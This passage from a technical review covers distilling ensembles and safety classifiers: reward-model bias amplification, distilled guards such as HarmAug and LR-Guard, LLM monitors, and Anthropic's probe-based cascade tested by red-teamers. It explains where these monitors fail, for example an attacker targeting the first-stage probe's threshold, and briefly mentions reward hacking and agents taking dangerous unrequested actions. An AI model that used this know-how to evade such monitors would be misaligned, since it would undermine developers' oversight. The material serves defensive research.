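Weight averaging can also be part of distillation. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, start from the student in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, whose subnetworks share most of their weights and each copy one member of the ensemble. Subnetwork m multiplies the shared weights θ by its own factors:

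θₘ = θ ∘ (rₘsₘᵀ)

Here ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and rₘ and sₘ are lists of numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared part has a million weights, and each subnetwork adds only 2,000 numbers. The researchers call the method LatentBE. After training, they average the factors to get one ordinary network.

All the factors start at 1, and training pulls them back towards 1, so that the subnetworks stay close enough for their weights to be averaged. In tests of networks with weights on the line between two subnetworks, the error rose between the two ends in a light ensemble without these precautions, but not in one with them.

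They also alter the training images. The earlier paper's alterations only had to make the teachers disagree. The new ones make the teachers disagree while the student's subnetworks still agree, because that is where the student has the most to learn about the ensemble's variety. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 and on corrupted versions of its images. The last column is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on the corrupted images, in percentage points.

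| Model | Time per picture | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | Confidence gap, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 0.390 ms | 81.4% | 51.1% | 11.4 |
| Ordinary distilled student | 0.107 ms | 79.1% | 48.8% | 34.1 |
| LatentBE | 0.107 ms | 79.5% | 50.0% | 32.1 |
| LatentBE, older altered pictures | 0.107 ms | 79.3% | 47.2% | 32.6 |
| LatentBE, new altered pictures | 0.107 ms | 80.0% | 51.4% | 20.8 |

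With the new pictures, the student was as accurate as the ensemble on corrupted pictures, but it was still much more overconfident. With the older alterations, it was less accurate on corrupted pictures than a student trained by ordinary distillation. Averaging the subnetworks did not reduce accuracy. The separate subnetworks scored 79.6% on the ordinary pictures and took almost three times as long to run.

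On another dataset, TinyImageNet, a network trained without a teacher reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the ensemble. The student trained by ordinary distillation kept 91% of the ensemble's 4.5-point gain, and LatentBE with the new pictures kept 97%. The experiments covered only image classification, and the alterations have no direct equivalent for text.

### When all members learn the same bias

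All of these methods depend on members making different mistakes, or on a model detecting inconsistencies in its training data. Neither helps when the preference data consistently favour the wrong feature. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) deliberately created such a case by training a language model to write two kinds of answers to prompts containing "can you": good answers that kept mentioning the word "AI", and bad answers that didn't.

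GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In the resulting preference data, 41% of pairs had the word "AI" only in the preferred answer, and 0.1% had it only in the rejected one. Human raters produced a similar imbalance. GPT-4.1 didn't favor the word itself, since in a separate test with pairs of similar answers it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on the preference data can't separate a preference for quality from a preference for the word.

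The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the data, and others using WARM and two more methods meant to prevent reward hacking, InfoRM and RRM. InfoRM tries to discard information about an answer that doesn't help predict preferences. RRM adds training pairs in which a good answer to a different prompt is labeled as the worse one. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the answer with "AI" in 1,000 pairs of otherwise similar answers. It also shows the highest share of answers containing the word during reinforcement learning. Before training, 19% of answers contained it.

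| Reward model | Prefers the answer with "AI" | Highest share of answers with "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

All four amplified the bias. InfoRM and RRM amplified it less, but the policies trained with them also improved less. Those policies beat the original model in at most 64% and 70% of comparisons, respectively, while the policy trained with WARM exceeded 90%.

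WARM's strong preference for the word "AI" is an expected effect of averaging. Suppose every member overrates answers with "AI" by 1 point, and other influences on the difference between two scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single member will score the answer with "AI" higher about 75% of the time. If averaging cuts the standard deviation to 0.6, this rises to about 95%, even though the bias is no larger. The measured scores fit this explanation. Answers with "AI" scored an average of 0.61 points higher in the ordinary model and 0.64 points higher in WARM, but the standard deviation of all scores was 1.68 in the ordinary model and only 0.97 in WARM.

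The other methods would probably have the same problem. Heads trained on these pairs would all learn to favour the word, so their disagreement wouldn't reveal the mistake. PURM would probably not increase σ much, because the word predicts the preferred answer so reliably. A distilled student would copy the bias too.

The use of "AI" increased partly because the original model's answers containing the word really were better. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred the answer without "AI" in 70% to 87% of the similar pairs, and best-of-K sampling still increased the word's use. To isolate the reward model's effect, they used reward models trained on the biased data to train two policies in which the word had no link to quality. Its use rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so the biased data alone had a smaller but still visible effect.

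Collecting new preference labels eventually helped. The researchers repeatedly had GPT-4.1 rank answers from the latest policy, added these rankings to the data and trained a new reward model. The word kept spreading quickly for three rounds. By then, both answers in most new pairs contained it, so preferring the word no longer helped to predict the ranking. Its spread slowed sharply in the fifth round, but so did the improvement in the policy's answers.

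## Distilled safety classifiers in use

Developers already distil safety classifiers, mainly to reduce the computing power needed to run them on phones, ordinary processors and services with heavy traffic. In all the distillation experiments below, the student learned from a single safety classifier, not an ensemble. The results therefore show how well a small model can reproduce a large one's classifications, but not how much of an ensemble's extra robustness it would keep. The most detailed example, from Anthropic, suggests having a smaller model screen everything and a larger one help decide the doubtful cases.

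### Small students of one large guard

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) distilled Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, into a student with 435 million. The student learned to match both the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels in the public dataset WildGuardMix. Lee and colleagues thought the dataset's harmful prompts had too little variety, so they got a small language model to write 100,000 more, even though it was trained to refuse such requests. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each prompt, and the teacher labelled the results.

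The table shows how well the models ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones on four test sets, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the model flags.

| Model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
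| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 88.7 | 48.2 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 77.2 |
| Student, original data | 78.7 | 68.4 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 79.6 |
| Student, with synthetic prompts | 87.9 | 75.5 | 88.4 | 82.7 | 83.6 |

Both students have a higher average than their teacher only because of ToxicChat, where the teacher did badly. On the other three sets, the teacher averages 86.7, the student trained with synthetic prompts 86.3 and the student trained without them 83.4. The students may also have learned from the correct labels to avoid some of the teacher's mistakes, so we can't credit distillation with the whole result.

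The synthetic prompts helped most on OpenAI's moderation data, where they closed 92% of the gap between student and teacher. This fits the earlier finding that students inherit more from a varied transfer set. But the synthetic prompts closed only 15% of the gap in F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one fixed threshold. The teacher scored 80.6, and the student scored 70.9 without the synthetic prompts and 72.4 with them. The student had learned to rank the moderation data almost as well as its teacher, but its threshold didn't suit that data. A developer who swaps a teacher for its student should therefore set the threshold again on data from actual use.

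In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (August 2026) distilled the same teacher, Llama Guard 3, into a range of small models that run on an ordinary processor. The teacher sorted about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm or marked them as safe, and the students trained on these labels. The table shows how often each model blocked the test prompts, whose labels did not come from the teacher.

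| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The DistilBERT student needed about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop processor. It blocked more harmful prompts than its teacher, but also twice as many harmless ones, so it may just flag prompts more readily. The training method contributes to this by giving extra weight to rare categories of harm. When the researchers removed the extra weight for another small student, the share of harmful prompts it blocked fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and its false alarm rate from 16.7% to 9.0%.

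Cruz Filho and colleagues describe the teacher as a ceiling on its students, because every student learns its blind spots. They corrected two obvious ones. The teacher often failed to flag personal information in a set of 1,711 records that all contained it, and it marked as safe some prompts from two collections that contain only harmful requests. Other blind spots are harder to find without independent labels.

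Harmful advice is one possible example. The teacher and even a student with 4 million parameters each put only about 14% of these prompts in the right category. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, since models of such different sizes all failed. However, the students all trained on the same teacher's verdicts, so they would share its errors whatever their size. If guards from other developers, trained on other data, also failed on these prompts, the definition would be the more likely cause.

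No one searched for a student's weaknesses in either the study's main test or its set of adversarial prompts, and the researchers left jailbreaks out of scope. The results show that a tiny student can nearly match its teacher on a fixed set of prompts, which is the easiest kind of robustness to keep.

### Ignoring the teacher where it is wrong

A developer who has correct labels can avoid copying some of the teacher's errors. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tried this with a teacher called ARBITER. Before ARBITER decides whether a prompt is harmful, it writes out the most plausible harmless and harmful readings and a comparison of the two. The student, LR-Guard, is about the same size but processes 32 specially trained tokens in a single pass instead of writing anything out. Training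 pushes its internal states on these tokens towards the teacher's states during the written reasoning. LR-Guard takes 0.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 9.8 for ARBITER.

The student always trains on the correct label. It also copies the teacher in full, but only when the teacher's verdict matches that label. Otherwise, the loss leaves out the verdict and the comparison and gives the two readings a quarter of their usual weight.

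The researchers trained a separate teacher and student on each of three datasets and tested every model on all three. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts.

| Training data | Teacher, same dataset | Student, same dataset | Teacher, average of other two | Student, average of other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 89.1 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 75.8 |
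| ToxicChat | 82.3 | 83.7 | 76.1 | 76.6 |

The student and teacher performed about equally well, including on unfamiliar datasets. The student scored higher in six of the nine tests, but the two were never more than 1.5 points apart, and the student's scores varied by up to about a point between training runs. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, the student missed 3.3% and the teacher missed 3.85%.

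Islam and colleagues didn't train a version that copied the teacher on every example, so we don't know how much their rule contributed. The rule also requires correct labels, so it can't be applied to the unlabelled prompts in a large transfer set. Training on labels can also reduce robustness. In the image experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, giving labels even a small weight removed most of the adversarial robustness that the student had learned from its teacher. Islam and colleagues didn't search for new attacks on either model, so their tests wouldn't reveal a similar loss.

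With an ensemble, a developer could apply the same rule to each member. Suppose five classifiers give a harmful prompt a 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 10% probability of being harmful. Leaving out the member that got it wrong raises the average from 68% to 82.5%. This gives the student a more accurate target, but the target no longer shows that the prompt can fool a classifier.

### Building the guard into the model

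*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate guard. The teacher was a language model paired with a single guard, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. When the guard classifies an answer as unsafe, the system replaces it with a fixed refusal. The student is the same language model with a "soft prompt", which consists of 100 lists of numbers placed in front of the user's text. Training adjusts only these numbers, so that the model gives its usual answer when the guard would have allowed it and refuses otherwise. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the soft prompt added 9% to the compute per token, compared with 39% for running the guard.

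The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a given prompt, let D be the total variation distance between the system's answers and the student's, which is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of answers. Taking the set of harmful answers gives

student's chance of a harmful answer ≤ system's chance of a harmful answer + D

If D is 0.05 on a prompt, the student can be at most 5 percentage points worse on that prompt. But training reduces D only on average over the training prompts. An attacker can look for prompts on which D is large, and the guarantee doesn't limit how large D can be.

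The choice of loss had a large effect on how often the student refused harmless prompts. Alfarra and colleagues trained one student with a loss based on total variation and another with the KL divergence, and the two were about equally safe on harmful prompts. Of 2,000 harmless prompts, the original language model refused 27.3%, the system with the guard 35.9%, the total variation student 36.1% and the KL student 84.6%. A test with only harmful prompts would not have shown this difference.

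The measured gain in safety also depended on the judge. On a set of harmful prompts, a larger Llama Guard model rated 71% of the answers from a 1-billion-parameter language model as safe. Granite Guardian, a guard from a different family, rated 92.25% of that model's answers as safe without the soft prompt and 98.25% with it. Granite Guardian's higher starting score left much less room for improvement. The student had also learned from a model in the same family as the first judge.

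Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the student inherits weaknesses from both the language model and the guard, and they expect that a strong attacker with access to the weights could defeat it. Against one well-known jailbreak, the soft prompt raised the share of safe answers from 37% to 77%. Almost a quarter were still unsafe, and no second model checks them because the guard has been removed.

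### When the task changes

A classifier may also have to judge things it was never trained on, because a company changes its rules or starts to monitor a new product. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studied this with Qwen3 language models. The models read a conversation and a question about it, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack, and answered with a single token. They learned mostly from correct labels rather than from a teacher model.

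Training on one task often helped with similar tasks, and generally helped less with less similar ones. A model trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks also got better at spotting AI agents that took dangerous actions nobody had asked for, improving 75% as much as a model trained directly on that task. Some robustness to attacks also carried over. When the cyberattack data included text meant to mislead the classifier, the model became harder to mislead with similar text in the agents' transcripts, although the size of this effect depended on a training setting.

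The training also caused two kinds of failure. In what Martin and Roger call overflowing, a model that had learned to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation when asked only about cyberattacks. In sticking, the model ignored a new question when the conversations looked like its training data. For example, when asked whether the user was French, it answered "yes" if the request was harmful, although it had answered correctly before training.

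Sticking is a particular risk for a distilled student. Suppose a company decides to allow questions about picking locks, which it has always blocked. If its ensemble consists of general language models that read the rules in their prompt, the company can edit the prompt. A student that learned the old verdicts may keep blocking the questions until the company distils it again. Martin and Roger largely fixed both failures by training the model on ordinary instructions after the classification task, with only a slight loss of accuracy. They recommend keeping the two stages separate because a classification example contributes only one token to the loss, while an ordinary answer contributed about 4,000 on average, so the classification task has little effect on the loss in a mixed batch.

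One of their experiments did use distillation, with the model as its own teacher. The model first reasoned at length about each conversation and gave a verdict. The researchers then trained it to give the same verdict immediately, in a single token, and repeated the process five times. The final model came close to one trained on correct labels. The model can keep improving because training on immediate verdicts also improves its reasoned ones. In a separate test with correct labels, this training raised a measure of how well the reasoned verdicts separated harmful from harmless cases from 0.84 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. But if the model confidently misjudges some kind of conversation even after reasoning, each round will train it to repeat the mistake.

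### A probe trained on a larger classifier's scores

Anthropic has published the most thorough test of a distilled safety classifier under attack. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations that the guarded language model computes anyway while it writes. After token t, the probe calculates

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all of the model's layers, w is a list of trained weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns zₜ into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, on an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

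The probe's teacher was one classifier, fine-tuned from the Claude Sonnet 4 language model. The classifier gave each training exchange a single score, but the probe has to score an exchange while the answer is still being written. Many harmful exchanges start harmlessly. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening.

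Cunningham and colleagues avoided this with two changes. They averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm, and they weighted the loss:

L = Σₜ vₜ × CE(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ)), with vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged output, y is the teacher's score for the whole exchange and CE is the cross-entropy. A token where z̄ is 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one where it is −4. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss, as long as it reacts strongly once the answer becomes harmful. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a high weight and a large penalty, which is useful because one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

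The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as one about three times larger, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Both changes to the training helped, as did reading all the layers instead of a few. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did.

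It isn't clear that distillation produced this result. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that training on plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels worked about as well as training on the teacher's scores, but they don't explain why. The teacher may have been so confident about most training exchanges that its scores were close to plain labels anyway. The probe may also have had enough examples not to need the extra information in soft scores, since using more than about a quarter of the data brought no improvement. Either way, a probe trained without a teacher would have been about as robust. If the teacher was more robust than the probe, distillation preserved almost none of that advantage. The paper gives no score for the teacher, so we can't check whether it was more robust.

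The attacks in this test were also fixed in advance. An attacker who could try one wording after another against the probe would probably succeed more often.

### An imperfect copy as an ensemble member

The probe was more useful in combination with another classifier. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers with a weighted average of their logits,

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

and the probe together with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain, even though that pair costs much more to run.

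The explanation seems to be that the probe makes different mistakes. Its scores had a lower rank correlation with those of the Haiku 4.5 classifier than the two external classifiers' scores had with each other. This is only indirect evidence, because the correlations compare scores, not errors. Averaging helps more when errors are less correlated. In a hypothetical case, averaging two equally accurate classifiers removes 10% of the error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but 30% if the correlation is 0.4.

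The researchers chose α separately for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set, which biases the results in favour of every combination. That bias probably doesn't explain the result, since equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

Most of the experiments in earlier sections treated imitation error as a loss, but here it can be an advantage, because a perfect copy of the Haiku 4.5 classifier would add nothing to an ensemble with it. The probe adds something because it uses the guarded model's own activations, so its errors differ from those of a classifier that reads the text.

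The probe's use of activations also limits what we can conclude about other students. The probe has few parameters, but its input comes from a frontier language model that has already processed the whole exchange. A small stand-alone student would have to process the exchange itself. To use a probe, a developer needs access to the guarded model's internals and has to train a new probe for each model. The probe might stop working if the developer used its score to train the guarded model, since Wong and colleagues found that a policy's activations can shift until a probe no longer detects reward hacking.

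### The probe as the first stage of a cascade

Anthropic's final system uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe reads every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the system also runs the Haiku 4.5 classifier. For these exchanges the final score is

z = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

and the system blocks the answer if z is too high. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

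The table compares it with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative compute | Vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
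| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Relative compute fell from 150 to 3.5, a factor of about 43. Part of the reduction came from a newer, better optimised version of the large classifier, which cut compute to a third without a cascade. The rest came from running that classifier less often and using almost no compute for the first stage. In the cascade of two external classifiers, the first stage used 77% of the compute, or 21.4 of the 27.8 units. Replacing it with a probe leaves 6.4 units, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10% reduces that to the reported 3.5.

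There is only weak evidence that the final system is also more robust. Its rate is based on one vulnerability, and the exchange classifier's rate is based on two. If both systems were equally robust and vulnerabilities were found independently of each other, the final system would look at least this much better about 55% of the time. Even in a comparison with the oldest system, which had 13 vulnerabilities, the same calculation gives 15%.

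The four systems also did not all guard the same language model. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made attacks easier to find, which counts in favour of the cascades. But the final system refused about a third more traffic than the exchange classifier, and a stricter system will usually stop more attacks.

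The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on who is looking for them. Participants in the reward programme tested the cascade of two external classifiers and found no single attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found such attacks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The figures support the conclusion that the final system held up about as well as the exchange classifier under similar attacks, using about a fortieth of the compute.

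### What the first stage misses

In a cascade, the second stage sees only what the first stage escalates. If the first stage fails to escalate a fraction m₁ of harmful exchanges, and the system then wrongly allows a fraction m₂ of those it does escalate, the total share missed is

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With m₁ at 2% and m₂ at 5%, the system misses 6.9% of harmful exchanges. Lowering m₂ to 1% cuts this to about 3%, but the system would still miss 2% even with a perfect second stage.

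The first stage can keep its miss rate low by escalating far more exchanges than the system will refuse. Anthropic's probe escalated about 110 exchanges for each one the system would have refused. Its miss rate at this setting should be well below the 1.4% in the red-team test, where the probe made the final decision and could refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. But an attacker can focus on the probe, because any harmful exchange that scores below its threshold gets through, however good the second stage is. Lowering the probe's score also helps the attacker after escalation, because that score makes up more than half of the final score.

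When a student only screens answers for a larger classifier, a score that is too high wastes one run of that classifier, but a score that is too low can let a harmful answer through. The usual squared error penalises both errors equally. A developer could instead penalise scores that are too low several times as heavily, and add attacks that got past the student to the transfer set, labelled with the ensemble's scores.

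This arrangement would also let a developer keep the full ensemble for difficult decisions. In Anthropic's final system, the second stage uses nearly all of the 3.5 units of compute. Running five classifiers of the same size at that stage would use about 17.5 units, which is still less than the 27.8 of the earlier cascade. The student would only need to flag exchanges for closer review, and the ensemble's votes and disagreement would still be available for those exchanges.

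To find out what the first stage misses, the developer could also send a random sample of the remaining traffic to the ensemble. Checking an extra 0.5% of all traffic would increase the second stage's workload by about 9%. This would reveal a common blind spot, such as a language the student handles badly, but would rarely catch a new jailbreak that only a few people use. If ten exchanges in a million contain the jailbreak, the sample has about a 5% chance of including any of them.
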